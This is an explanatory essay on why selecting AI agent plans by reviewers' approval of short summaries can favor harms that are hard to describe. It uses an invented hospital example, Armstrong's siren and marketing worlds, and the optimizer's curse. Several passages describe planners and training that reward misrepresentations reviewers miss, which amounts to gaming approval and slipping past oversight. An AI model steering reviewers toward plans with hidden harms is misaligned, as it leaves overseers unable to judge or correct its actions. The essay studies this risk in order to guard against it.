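# Why choosing AI plans by their summaries can favor harms that are hard to describe

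## Choosing plans by approval of a summary

AI agents are programs that use a language model to edit files, run commands, visit websites and send messages. Many can write a plan and wait for a person to approve it before they start. That person seldom works through everything the agent would do. Usually they read a page or a few bullet points, then either approve the plan or ask for a better one.

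In this arrangement, people pick the plan whose summary they like best. According to one argument from AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, an AI that searches hard enough for plans with likeable summaries will tend to find plans whose bad effects do not show in a summary. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if every sentence of the summary is true.

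### The set-up

An AI system, called the planner, proposes candidate plans. The planner or another program writes a short summary of each one. A reviewer reads and scores the summaries, and the plan whose summary scores highest goes ahead. The reviewer can be a person, a committee, or a *reward model*, a model that developers train on human judgments to predict which outputs people will prefer.

In this argument, a *plan* is a course of action together with everything it would cause if carried out, including effects nobody knows about. A *summary* is the short account that reviewers use to judge the plan. By these definitions, the document a coding agent labels "plan" is a summary, and the plan also includes effects such as a bug that appears eight months later.

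Each plan then has two numbers attached to it. The *approval score*, A, is how highly a reviewer (or a reward model standing in for one) rates the plan from its summary. The *true value*, V, is how good the plan would be by the reviewers' own standards if they knew all its effects. V involves no outside morality that the reviewers might reject. It is what they themselves would think with the full facts in front of them. The gap between the two, A − V, is the *evaluation error*, positive when approval overstates the plan and negative when approval understates it. Written out:

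A = V + (A − V)

This is simple algebra, but it shows that a plan can rank first by being good or by being overrated. The procedure selects the plan with the highest A, although the people wanted the one with the highest V.

The same distinction applies to bad effects. A *describable harm* is one that a reviewer can recognize from the summary, so it lowers approval. A *hidden harm*, H, does not lower approval because the summary does not convey it, even if no one meant to hide it.

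### A hospital group and its waiting times

In an invented example, a hospital group asks an AI to cut waiting times. The AI proposes three plans, and the directors will read a half-page summary of each.

One plan closes the smallest clinic and moves its staff to the busiest sites. Waits get shorter, but some patients lose the clinic near their home. Any honest half-page summary will mention the closure, and the directors will rate the plan lower because of it.

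Another plan ranks departments every week by waiting time and pays a bonus to the fastest. This discourages staff from reporting near-misses, which are mistakes that could have hurt a patient but didn't. When a nurse reports one, the inquiry takes staff away from patients for an afternoon, and the department loses its place in the ranking. Staff are still allowed to report near-misses, but they do it a little less each month. After two years, the group learns about a confusing drug label only when someone gets the wrong drug.

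The last plan adds evening appointments, which helps somewhat and does no particular damage.

| Plan | Shorter waits | Describable harm | Hidden harm | A | V | A − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a clinic | +60 | −25 | 0 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Rank departments | +55 | 0 | −40 | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| Evening appointments | +30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The directors choose the ranking, which is the worst of the three by their own standards. In this table, the evaluation error equals the hidden harm only because the example leaves out every other source of error. Real directors might also overestimate how many patients want 8 p.m. appointments, or miss a benefit that the half-page summary omitted.

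The loss of near-miss reports is hard to capture in a summary because it is slow and spread over hundreds of people who each change their habits slightly. Its only visible sign is a falling number of reported mistakes, which looks like good news. But whether a harm is hidden depends on the particular summary and reader. A patient-safety officer might see the word "ranking" and guess the rest, in which case A would fall and the harm would count as describable. The half-page could also state outright that departments must absorb the time they spend on inquiries. If the directors read that sentence and draw no conclusion from it, the harm still counts as hidden, because their approval does not drop.

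### Comparing, revising, training

The simplest search is *best-of-N*, in which the planner draws N candidates and the one with the highest score wins. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) built a working system of this kind in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. Their agent takes over a computer after an AI has caused some damage, such as posting a file of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel, and has to put things right. A language model writes ten recovery plans in plain words. A small reward model, trained on 1,130 human comparisons between pairs of plans, scores the ten texts, and the agent carries out the top one.

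Li and colleagues would have preferred to score the full record of the agent's actions. They judged that paying people to annotate such records would cost too much at scale, so they used the plan's text instead. Based on human judges' comparisons of complete action records from 50 test tasks, people would prefer the agent with the reward model to the same agent without it an estimated 67% of the time. Choosing plans by approval of their text can therefore improve results when there are ten candidates and the tasks are short.

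However, the comparisons behind A came from people who rated each plan on eight qualities, including whether it avoided creating new harms, based on a description of the situation and the text of the plan. They could not mark a plan down for a side effect they could not work out from those texts. They also disagreed a great deal. On the 130 pairs that two people rated independently, agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues interpret this as real disagreement about what a good recovery is. Whether or not that is right, a reward model trained on such data predicts a rough average of reviewers' judgments, and any one reviewer's A could be quite different.

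People can also search by revising one plan until they approve it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes this process for Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. A user who does not like a proposed plan can pick "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes the same loop for an agent that writes research reports. The user requests a plan, refines it over as many turns as needed, and then approves it. The user never sees a list of candidates but still chooses among plans. In the hospital example, the first draft closes a clinic, and the directors object. The second keeps the clinic but cuts follow-up visits, and they object again. The third ranks departments, nobody objects, and work begins. The directors have gone through three plans and kept the one whose summary they did not object to.

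Asking for revisions until a plan is approved is mathematically similar to choosing from a list of plans. Suppose a fraction p of the planner's drafts would satisfy the reviewer, and each draft is independent of the others. The reviewer then sees 1/p drafts on average, or twenty if one in twenty would be satisfactory. Real drafts are not independent, because the planner uses the reviewer's comments. The reviewer objects to harms that can be described, and the planner removes them, but hidden harms draw no objection and can remain. A rewrite may even introduce a new hidden harm. In *Adjusting Codex plan mode*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user complains that Codex, the company's programming agent, rewrites the entire plan when asked for a small change, even when told to leave everything else alone. That is one person's report, but where this holds, each request for a revision produces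 a new candidate plan.

Revision can also do good. A director who asks "what happens to incident reports under this ranking?" turns a hidden harm into one that can be described. The revision loop still selects for approval, and how much damage that does depends on what the reviewer thinks to ask.

The remaining form is to train the planner on past approval. Developers collect ratings of earlier plans and adjust the model to produce the highly rated kinds more often. Suppose that, before training, nine in ten of the planner's proposals for hospitals involve reorganizing clinics and one in ten involves ranking departments. Plans to rank departments get better ratings, and each round of training doubles their odds relative to clinic plans. After five rounds the odds have gone from 1:9 to 32:9, and 78% of proposals involve ranking departments. The directors now ask for one plan and accept it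 on first reading. They see no sign of a search because it happened earlier, in training, when the planner produced many plans for other people and the well-liked kinds became more common.

A person who reviews a single proposal may therefore be looking at a plan selected from a very large number of candidates, so the number of plans on the reviewer's screen can be a poor guide to how hard the system selects. The three forms of selection also combine easily. A planner trained on approval can draft ten plans internally, show the best one, and revise it on request.

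### Why people want this arrangement

When an agent needs approval before acting, people keep the final say. The agent cannot close a clinic on its own, and if a plan turns out badly, the person who approved it can be held responsible. Judging a plan also seems much easier than making one, just as a diner can judge a meal without being able to cook it, but people dispute whether this holds for harms that the plan's summary leaves out.

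Developers add a more practical reason, which is that changing a plan is much faster than undoing code. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, gives this reason for letting users of its agent Junie revise a plan as often as they like before work starts. Anthropic's course lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* similarly argues that when the design is reviewed before the agent has written any code, changing course means editing a document.

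Another reason is the volume of what agents do. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* provides a template for planning documents and reports that a very similar one let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. Hardly anyone will read a seven-hour log. When Google launched its Antigravity programming platform in late 2025, it said that scrolling through the raw record of an agent's actions is tedious, so the agent produces task lists and plans that let people check its logic "at a glance". These are all sensible reasons for the reviewer to read something much shorter than the plan, which is the only assumption the argument starts from.

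### How agents present plans in 2026

By 2026 the approval step had become a standard feature of programming agents. GitHub (2026) announced in January that its Copilot command-line agent would ask questions about the scope of a request and build a structured plan before writing any code. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends a similar mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, dated July 2026, the user can preview the plan, then approve it, request changes, comment on particular lines or quit. The preview appears even when the user has told the agent not to ask about individual actions.

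These documents can be very short. The sample in Anthropic's lesson, for a page where insurance customers can check their claims, lists three files, three steps, one risk (another system accepts only 50 requests per second) and the tests that will prove the change works. The lesson tells engineers to ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options the agent passed over. It also tells them to keep revising until a colleague who never saw the conversation could implement the change from the document alone. The questions are good, but the stopping rule only checks that the instructions are complete. A document can meet it and still omit most of the work's effects.

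OpenAI has at times asked users to approve an even shorter summary. A change to the Codex source code from 30 January 2026, *plan mode*, added a checkpoint at which the user first approved a "Proposed Plan (TL;DR)" of three to five bullet points, before the agent had written the full plan. OpenAI may have changed this since.

The practice has also moved beyond software. Anthropic sells an agent called Cowork for office work such as expense reports, contract review and presentations. *Get started with Claude Cowork* tells users to review the agent's approach and "then let it run". According to the product page, *Claude Cowork*, the agent shows its plan and waits for approval "before anything significant" if it has the right permission settings.

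After approving a plan, the person may decide little else. A user who approves a plan in Claude Code can check each edit by hand or switch to auto mode, in which, as Anthropic explains, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. That model blocks actions that go beyond the request or that appear to follow hostile instructions the agent has read. Neither condition would apply to a ranking of hospital departments that the directors had asked for and approved.

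Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take single actions, and suggests that such review can become a habit. Users seem to give plans more attention. According to the software site Hyrax, Anthropic has also reported that users reject 39% of plans. This figure is secondhand, and a rejection may often mean a request for changes. If the figure is right and every draft has the same chance of being accepted, users see about 1.6 drafts for each plan they accept. That is very mild selection, milder than the best-of-ten in the recovery experiment, though it counts only the drafts that users saw.

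## The argument, premise by premise

The recovery agent chose among ten plans, and people who use Claude Code may see only one or two drafts for each plan they accept. The argument is easier to follow when the search covers an enormous number of options. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described the extreme case in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), in which people choose among whole future worlds.

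### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong starts with a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. People keep the AI confined and let it do only one job, which is to design future worlds for them to inspect, each with a set of steps that would bring that world about. If they approve a world, the steps go ahead. The AI has to do all of this honestly, so it controls only which worlds it shows.

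The AI will look for a *siren world*, one that people find irresistible but that conceals something terrible. Armstrong describes how he might fall for one himself. At first the world looks complicated and wrong, but something in it draws him in. The longer he studies it, the better he seems to understand his own values, including some he had never been able to put into words. Whenever he has a doubt, a closer look settles it. The world contains suffering, but at a level of detail that no human mind will ever reach.

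This is possible because a world is far more complex than even the best criteria for inspecting it. Armstrong uses the term *inspection criteria* for everything people bring to the task: their values, the questions they ask, the measures they use to summarize what they see, and any clever methods for finding out what is really happening. The AI can satisfy all of these criteria and still have many ways to cause harm.

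Armstrong then removes the AI from the argument, since the evil designer served only to show that siren worlds exist. If a designer could find such a world, it was already among the possible ones, and a search through all possible worlds would come across it too. The people running the search would find it just as irresistible.

Armstrong himself points out that even if a siren world exists, it may not be the one people choose. A siren world needs both the harm and everything required to conceal it, so there may be far more worlds that look wonderful because they are wonderful. People who picked at random from the top-ranked worlds might well get a good one.

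Armstrong answers that the highest-scoring worlds are of a different kind, *marketing worlds*, in which everything serves to impress the inspector. Such a world need not contain any hidden evil. A good world scores lower because it uses some of its resources for other things, and its people don't keep announcing that they are happy in case someone is watching. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for the highest score from an outside observer. One looks after people who are happy and live as they like. The other runs human-like puppets and can make them appear to feel anything. The second should win because it controls everything the observer can measure.

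A siren world is bad by definition. A marketing world is selected without regard to whether it is good, so it could in principle be good, though Armstrong thinks it may well be terrible. The plan to rank hospital departments is closer to a marketing world, because the loss of near-miss reports is an unintended by-product of what makes the waits shorter.

Armstrong also writes in his post that if people rely on a summary function instead of inspecting the worlds, the search will turn up whatever can pass or fool that function. Adding stages does not change this. If the summary is followed by an automated check and then a quick look by a person, the search favors worlds that pass the summary, pass the check and persuade the person.

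One commenter on the post objected that nobody has the computing power to search through possible universes. Armstrong replied that people might one day ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result, and approve or disapprove. The approval step in a 2026 programming agent is a small version of that, without a reliable simulation. The same commenter suggested that the problem was overfitting, which happens when a statistical model fits the random noise in its data. Armstrong thought the problem was close to overfitting but different, because the search selects for people's approval of the choice, when they wanted a good choice. If he is right, collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help much.

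### The five premises

The same reasoning applies to ordinary plans and their summaries. It rests on five premises:

1. A summary omits most of a plan's effects.
2. Some harms resist description, even when the writer is honest.
3. Reviewers choose on the basis of the summary alone.
4. Some top-scoring plans owe their score to hidden harm, because the harm buys a benefit that reviewers can see.
5. The search is wide enough to find those plans.

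All five premises hold in the hospital example. The directors chose from half-page summaries, and an honest writer could easily leave out the slow drop in near-miss reports. Fewer reports also mean that staff spend less time on inquiries, which accounts for part of the shorter waits. The ranking was one of only three candidates, so even a very small search was wide enough to include it. People dispute premise 4 the most, because avoiding a harm may often be easier than hiding it.

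### Why the planner's motives don't matter

None of the premises is about what the planner wants. This matters because a common reason for trusting an AI adviser is that it doesn't want anything. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar argument for AI "tools" as opposed to AI agents. As *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* presents it, a tool calculates from a set of data which action would maximize some parameter, then summarizes the calculation in a user-friendly way. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky sees no reason to expect intentional trickery because the tool has no overarching want.

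He may well be right about trickery. But if the parameter is the directors' predicted approval, the tool puts the department ranking first and displays an accurate half-page about it. The tool has then followed its instructions perfectly and still recommended the worst plan. A tool that maximized patients' health over the next five years would do better, if someone could specify how to predict their health.

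Truthfulness doesn't solve this either. True statements in a well-chosen order can persuade people of a great deal, and a planner can learn to order them that way without intending to manipulate anyone, as long as its training rewarded whatever convinced people. You could say that the training and the selection together deceive the reviewers, even though every statement is true. The reviewers stay in control in the sense that nothing happens without their approval, but they can still approve a plan whose consequences they don't foresee.

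Some AI safety researchers make a more general version of this point with an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. Suppose someone asks it for a plan to cure cancer, and imagine a list of all possible plans, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of them fail. Many of those that work involve gathering money, laboratories and influence, because these help with almost any goal. Most ways of gathering them hurt people somehow, because a plan can work without meeting the many extra conditions needed to respect everything people care about. The danger is therefore in the list before anyone chooses a plan or acts on it, and an honest oracle passes it on by reading out the top entry.

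Reading the plans and rejecting the harmful ones doesn't solve the problem, because a reviewer can still miss hidden harms. These mistakes matter more when good plans are rare. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is good, and a reviewer approves every good plan but also one in 1,000 bad ones. Out of 10,000 plans, the reviewer approves the good one and about ten bad ones, so an approved plan is bad about ten times out of eleven.

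The oracle argument would also imply that it is dangerous to ask a computer how to win at chess, yet chess programs have beaten grandmasters for decades without hurting anyone. The usual reply is that a chess program searches only through moves on a board. That seems right for chess, but it doesn't settle how much contact with the outside world makes a task dangerous. The danger might begin with founding a company, or only with something closer to curing cancer. Nobody has a good way to draw the line, so the claim that most working plans on the list are harmful is a guess. The argument about summaries requires only that some plans near the top of the list are harmful.

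### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw at least three conclusions from this reasoning, and they are easy to mix up.

| Conclusion | Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The harms that survive review are mostly hidden ones | Premises 1 to 3 |
| Middle | Hidden harm in the chosen plan grows as the search widens | All five premises |
| Strong | The chosen plan is worse than an unselected one | Usually all five, plus hidden harm large enough to outweigh what selection gains |

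The weak conclusion is little help in judging whether review is a good idea, as an example with 100 plans shows. Forty plans have a describable harm, forty have a hidden harm, and twenty have no harm. The reviewers reject every plan with a describable harm and pick at random from the remaining sixty.

Forty of those sixty have a hidden harm, so the share with hidden harm has risen from 40% to 67%. But the share with any harm has fallen from 80% to 67%. If all the harms are equally bad, the review helped. These numbers don't support the strong conclusion that the review backfired.

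The rise to 67% also depends on the assumption that no plan has both kinds of harm. If the two kinds occur independently, 16 of the 100 plans have both, and rejection leaves 60 plans. Of these, 24 have a hidden harm, which is 40%, the same share as before the review. The weak conclusion still holds, because every remaining harm is hidden.

Even the weak conclusion, that harms which get through are mostly hard to describe, can be false. If 40 plans in 100 have a describable harm and only two have a hidden one, reviewers who miss one describable harm in ten let through four describable harms and at most two hidden ones. The weak conclusion requires reviewers to be good at catching describable harms, and hidden harms to be common enough to outnumber the describable ones that reviewers miss.

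**The middle conclusion** involves search, while the weak one needs only a single yes-or-no decision on each plan. Here the planner draws candidates at random in the same proportions as the original 100 plans, none of which has both kinds of harm. In the "no advantage" column below, reviewers give plans with a describable harm the lowest scores, and all other plans tie. In the other column, ten of the forty plans with a hidden harm get the highest scores, because the hidden harm saves money or time that appears in the summary as a benefit.

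| Candidates compared | Chance that the chosen plan has a hidden harm: no advantage | Chance with an advantage for ten plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 56% | 58% |
| 10 | 67% | 86% |
| 50 | 67% | 99.8% |

Without the advantage, the chance of hidden harm levels off at 67% after a handful of candidates, but with it, the chance keeps rising toward certainty as the search grows. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, that hidden harm brings visible benefit. Premise 5 matters because the advantaged plans might be rare. Here they are one in ten, so a search through fifty candidates almost always finds one, but it would almost never find one if they were one in a million.

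**The strong conclusion**, which would make people give up on choosing by approval, needs more than the five premises. It also depends on how bad the hidden harm is. In the hospital example, the ranking has a true value of 15 and the three plans average about 27, so the directors would have done better on average by choosing at random. Now suppose the loss of near-miss reports lowers the ranking's true value by 20 points instead of 40. Its true value is then 35, which is above the new average of about 33 and equal to the best alternative. The approval scores are the same in both cases, with the ranking at 55, so the directors choose it either way and can't tell the two cases apart.

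If hidden harms are bad enough, the strong conclusion can hold with hardly any search. In the 100-plan example, if all plans have equal benefits, rejecting the plans with describable harms makes the average plan worse when a hidden harm is more than one and a half times as bad as a describable one. This happens because no plan in the example has both kinds of harm, so plans with a hidden harm pass review more often than the average plan.

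It is reasonable to doubt the strong conclusion. The plan with the highest approval can differ from the plan with the highest true value without being low in value. If approval has anything to do with value, the best-liked plan should by default be better than a random one. Armstrong answers that the best way of seeming good may rule out being good, as with the puppeteer who puts everything into appearances. Whether that is true of ordinary plans depends on how large the hidden harms get as scores rise, which the five premises don't determine.

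### Is what the summary omits important?

Premise 1 is obviously true, but someone could reply that it is harmless. For example, a bus map leaves out nearly everything about a city, and people can still use it to get to work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, claims that an AI that perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the people giving them. Two AI safety researchers discuss this claim in the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. One doubts that slightly biased ratings could be so dangerous. The other defends the claim but grants that an approximate measure is fine if it is approximately right everywhere. A measure that is wildly wrong for some options is dangerous because a powerful search can select those options.

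The doubter replies that small inaccuracies matter too. At age 20, for example, the doubter decided to read as many pages per day as possible, and predictably drifted toward lighter books. Page count may be a decent measure of how much someone reads until they start using it to choose what to read.

Premise 1 should therefore claim only that, for some of the available plans, the omitted effects would change the reviewers' minds. I think this is plausible for a hospital policy that affects thousands of people. It is probably false for a change to a button's color, so a three-line summary of that plan is fine.

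### Can't someone just write the harm down?

Even a harm that fits in a short sentence, such as "Staff will report fewer near-misses", is easy to describe only once you know to look for it. This is the reply to the objection to premise 2 that any harm can be put into words. Before knowing which harm to look for, the writer has to choose from thousands of effects to fill half a page. Examples of hidden harm always make the problem look easier than it is, because they have to state the harm.

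Sometimes the reasons behind a plan are also too long to convey. A chess program may recommend a pawn move after examining billions of positions. It can report that the other moves lose, but nobody can check this by reading the report. Other plans are partly undecided. If an AI proposes to study waiting times for a year and then let a committee set targets, the effects depend on choices the committee hasn't made, so an honest summary can describe the committee but not the effects.

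Readers can also understand a harm perfectly and still give it too little weight. The defender in the dialogue cites from memory research suggesting that the length of people's daily commute affects their happiness much more than they expect, and describes theme park visits where waiting in line took up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memories. If a plan to move an office adds twenty minutes to everyone's commute, reviewers may mark it down too little even when the summary states this outright, and the part of the harm they fail to count is a hidden harm.

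Premise 2 is about harms that everyone would recognize if they could see them coming, such as a patient getting the wrong drug. A more philosophical objection is that a harm so subtle that nobody can be made to see it may not be a harm. This is mostly right, since an effect that wouldn't bother fully informed reviewers doesn't lower a plan's true value, but it doesn't apply to the harms in premise 2.

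The most hopeful reply is that the planner might know about the harm even if the reviewers don't. The doubter in the dialogue asks whether human ratings would be safe if people could read everything the AI knows. The defender says maybe, but adds that the AI may never have thought about the effect. Selection could even favor planners that don't think about such effects. Of two equally honest planners, one might consider how a ranking affects incident reports, mention it, and lose points. The other might never consider it, submit a half-page summary that leaves it out, and win. After many rounds of training on such results, planners would tend to stop considering incident reports. Asking them to be honest would not bring the subject back, because they would not be withholding anything.

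### Do reviewers really rely on the summary alone?

Taken literally, premise 3 is often false. The directors know how the AI's previous plans turned out. They can phone a nurse before they decide, and they can cancel the ranking after six months.

The phone call is the easier case for the argument, because you can count the nurse's answer as part of what the reviewers see and then say that the choice depends only on that. Armstrong similarly defines the inspection criteria to include every method people use to judge a world, which is why he can claim that there is no way around the problem. But a definition that broad guarantees only that some gap remains, not how large it is. If the nurse brings up incident reports, the directors choose something else.

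Canceling the plan later is different because it happens after the choice and doesn't depend on a summary. It can work very well when a harm shows up early. In the hospital it would probably fail, because the directors would take the falling number of reported mistakes as a reason to continue.

Training makes premise 3 harder to avoid. As the doubter in the dialogue explains, raters who give feedback on an AI's outputs discourage the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss, so accidental misrepresentation can become more sophisticated. The doubter considers having people rate a fixed collection of outcomes, taken from news reports or fiction, so that no AI is adapting to the raters as they work. Developers would train a reward model on those ratings. But the next AI would train against the reward model and learn to exploit its mistakes instead.

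Both researchers agree that this particular problem would mostly go away if the reviewers were omniscient, since A would then equal V and no harm could stay hidden. The defender doubts that this would settle what the AI ends up pursuing outside training. Real reviewers are far from omniscient, but they can avoid a bad choice without knowing everything about a plan, as the hospital directors could have done with one more fact.

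## The optimizer's curse

Suppose the hospital directors learn that half-page summaries omit an average of about 13 points of harm per plan, so they subtract 13 from every score. Their scores are now right on average across the three plans, but the department ranking still wins by 20 points, and the directors still overrate it by about 27.

So reviewers can be right on average about a set of plans and wrong about the one they pick. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this is a general risk of ranking options by uncertain estimates. The paper comes from decision analysis, a field that helps people choose by calculating how much each option is worth.

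### Why the winning estimate is too high

Smith and Winkler use an option's "true value" to mean the value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. The decision maker has only an estimate, perhaps from a $50,000 consulting study when the full answer would cost millions. In this report, the estimate is the approval score A and the true value is V.

They assume that every estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that if many teams independently studied the same option, their estimates would average out to its true value. Reviewers who read summaries probably don't meet this standard, but the result holds even if they do.

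Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. It follows that:

A(winner) − V(winner) ≥ A(best) − V(best)

If we repeat the exercise many times with the same options and fresh errors, the best option stays the same. Its estimate is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero and the left-hand side averages zero or more. The winner changes from round to round depending on the errors, so its estimate can be too high on average even though each option's estimate is unbiased. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), the winner will on average turn out worse than its estimate unless the estimates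 always pick out the best option.

### How large the disappointment gets

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate of their value is random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between −1 and 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a decision maker who chooses that option and trusts its estimate will overestimate its value by an average of 0.85.

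The disappointment grows with the number of options:

| Worthless options compared | Average winning estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler's figures stop at ten options, but the last two rows come from the same calculation. The overestimate grows slowly as the number of options increases. If reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-looking of ten worthless plans scores about 15, and the best-looking of a thousand scores about 32.

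Three equal options are the worst case, because even perfect estimates couldn't tell them apart. When the options differ, the estimates pick the best one more often and the disappointment shrinks. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the disappointment is 0.54 and the estimates pick the best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler originally reported a disappointment of 0.22 for this case because of a faulty simulation, and published the corrected figure later (Smith and Winkler 2007). With true values three units apart, the disappointment is 0.07 and the estimates pick the best option 98% of the time. Ben-Haim's notes reprinted the original figures twelve years after the correction.

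The old figure seems to be the gap between the winning estimate and the value of the best option. The remaining 0.32 of the disappointment comes from sometimes choosing an option that isn't the best. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, treats overestimating the winner and regretting the choice as separate problems, and shows that the best correction depends on which one the decision maker cares about. With three worthless options, there is nothing to regret because every choice is equally good. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, explains that the curse is that the optimizer expects too much, not that it decides badly.

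The optimizer's curse comes from errors that differ between plans, not from errors that affect all plans alike. If the hospital directors misjudge how many patients will come next year, for example, that may raise or lower all their scores by about the same amount. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner usually looks too good. If the errors always match, the winner looks too good half the time and too bad half the time, so the average disappointment is zero.

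### Plans that are hard to evaluate

So far every estimate has been equally noisy. Yudkowsky gives an example with unequal noise. Five actions are each worth 10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Another five are each worth −20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased.

The highest estimate among the good actions is usually about 12. Each of the five bad actions has a 37% chance of exceeding that, so a bad action has the highest estimate about nine times in ten. When it does, its estimate averages about 108, but choosing it yields −20. Choosing the highest estimate therefore yields about −17 on average, while choosing at random would yield −5. The strong conclusion, that the selected plan is worse than one chosen at random, holds here even though no estimate is biased.

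The example is extreme because the noisy actions are also the bad ones. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 post by a blogger called titotal, simulates a milder case, in which a charity evaluator compares thirty ways to save lives. Half have solid evidence and half are speculative. The two groups are equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates are four times as large. A speculative charity has the top estimate 93% of the time, and it is usually the wrong choice. The evaluator would save nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative group and funding the charity with the highest estimate among those with solid evidence.

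Plans also differ in how accurately the directors can score them from a summary. From half a page, they can learn most of what they need to know about evening appointments, such as the hours, the staff and the cost. To score a plan that changes how hundreds of people behave at work, they have to guess how those people will respond, and the guess could be far off in either direction. If they guess too optimistically, they rank the plan near the top, but if they guess too pessimistically, they reject it and never discover the mistake. So when a planner submits many proposals of both kinds, the directors will approve too many of the hard-to-evaluate ones.

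### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which is what the decision maker would have expected of such an option before studying it. This is a Bayesian method, meaning that it treats an estimate as evidence to weigh against earlier expectations. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the formula is:

revised estimate = α × A + (1 − α) × m

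α = 1 / (1 + (s_E / s_V)²)

Here m and s_V are the average and standard deviation of the true values of options of this kind, and s_E is the standard deviation of the errors. The factor α is the weight given to the estimate. It is close to 1 if the errors are small compared with the real differences between options, one half if the two are equally large, and close to 0 if the errors are much larger. The revision pulls every estimate toward m, so statisticians call it *shrinkage*.

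In titotal's simulation, the average charity saves no lives, and the true values have a standard deviation of 100 lives. For charities with solid evidence, the errors have a standard deviation of 50, so α is 0.8 and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. If all thirty charities have solid evidence, the one with the highest estimate typically saves about 50 fewer lives than estimated. After the correction, its estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The correction doesn't change which charity wins, because multiplying every estimate by 0.8 keeps them in the same order.

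Correcting for the curse changes the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. For speculative charities, the errors have a standard deviation of 200 and α is 0.2, so one of them needs an estimate four times as high to tie with a charity that has solid evidence. The corrected ranking picks a charity with solid evidence 90% of the time, and its choice between the two groups is right about 75% of the time.

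The correction also fixes the choice in Yudkowsky's example. The ten true values average −5 with a standard deviation of 15, which gives an α of 0.98 for the good actions and 0.02 for the bad ones. An estimate of 12 for a good action becomes 11.7, while an estimate of 108 for a bad action becomes −2.5. A bad action would need an estimate of about 750 to be chosen, which is unlikely enough to ignore.

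Picking the option with the highest revised estimate does not bring the curse back, as long as the prior is right. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post about this remedy, objected that it should, since the revised figures are estimates too. But each revised estimate is the option's average true value given all the scores the decision maker has seen, and picking the highest uses only those same scores, so it adds no new error. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives this proof and shows that choosing by revised estimates also does at least as well, on average, as choosing by the original ones.

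By the same reasoning, the directors' 13-point deduction would have worked if hidden harm were unrelated to the score. High-scoring plans would then have the same average hidden harm as all the others, and subtracting that average would leave no disappointment. The deduction fails in the hospital because the hidden harm helps to raise the score. Even with the optimizer's curse, the argument therefore still needs premise 4, that hidden harm produces a visible benefit.

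### When the correction is wrong

The remedy works only if the prior and the assumed errors are right. Someone who believes that true values vary enormously will hardly shrink the estimates, and will be disappointed if the real differences are small. In practice, people observe only estimates, which mix true values with errors. GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, but it multiplies its estimates for deworming programs by 0.13 because the evidence that deworming raises incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. titotal thinks adjustments like this may not be enough, because they treat each program separately and ignore the effect of choosing among programs.

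Yudkowsky objects that a search will find whatever mistakes the correction contains. Suppose someone applies the correction to his ten actions but wrongly believes that the estimate for one of the bad ones is as precise as those for the good ones. The correction then hardly shrinks that estimate, and the bad action is chosen 37% of the time. If the search turns up ten bad actions misjudged in the same way, one of them is chosen 99% of the time. The correction still works for every action whose noise the person assessed correctly, but the chosen action is almost always one of the others.

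In the hospital, the dangerous plans would be those that look easy to evaluate but aren't. The directors may know to distrust their scores for a complete reorganization, but a weekly ranking of departments looks familiar, and they may be confident that they understand it.

One response is to design an AI that treats approval as uncertain evidence of what people want and becomes more accurate as it learns. Yudkowsky replies that learning can close the gap between the AI's current estimate and the target its developers defined, but not the gap between that target and what people really value. If the target is the directors' approval of half-page summaries, the AI may learn to predict that approval perfectly, and ranking plans by it can still favor harms that are hard to describe. Early on, the AI's uncertainty might make it cautious about unusual plans. It loses that caution once it can predict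 the directors well, even though their approval is no closer to what people value.

I think this objection is right about what the formula can guarantee, but it doesn't show that shrinkage is useless. A rough correction that still overrates speculative plans can be better than none, especially when the search is small and unlikely to find the worst mistakes.

### The winner's curse and Goodhart's law

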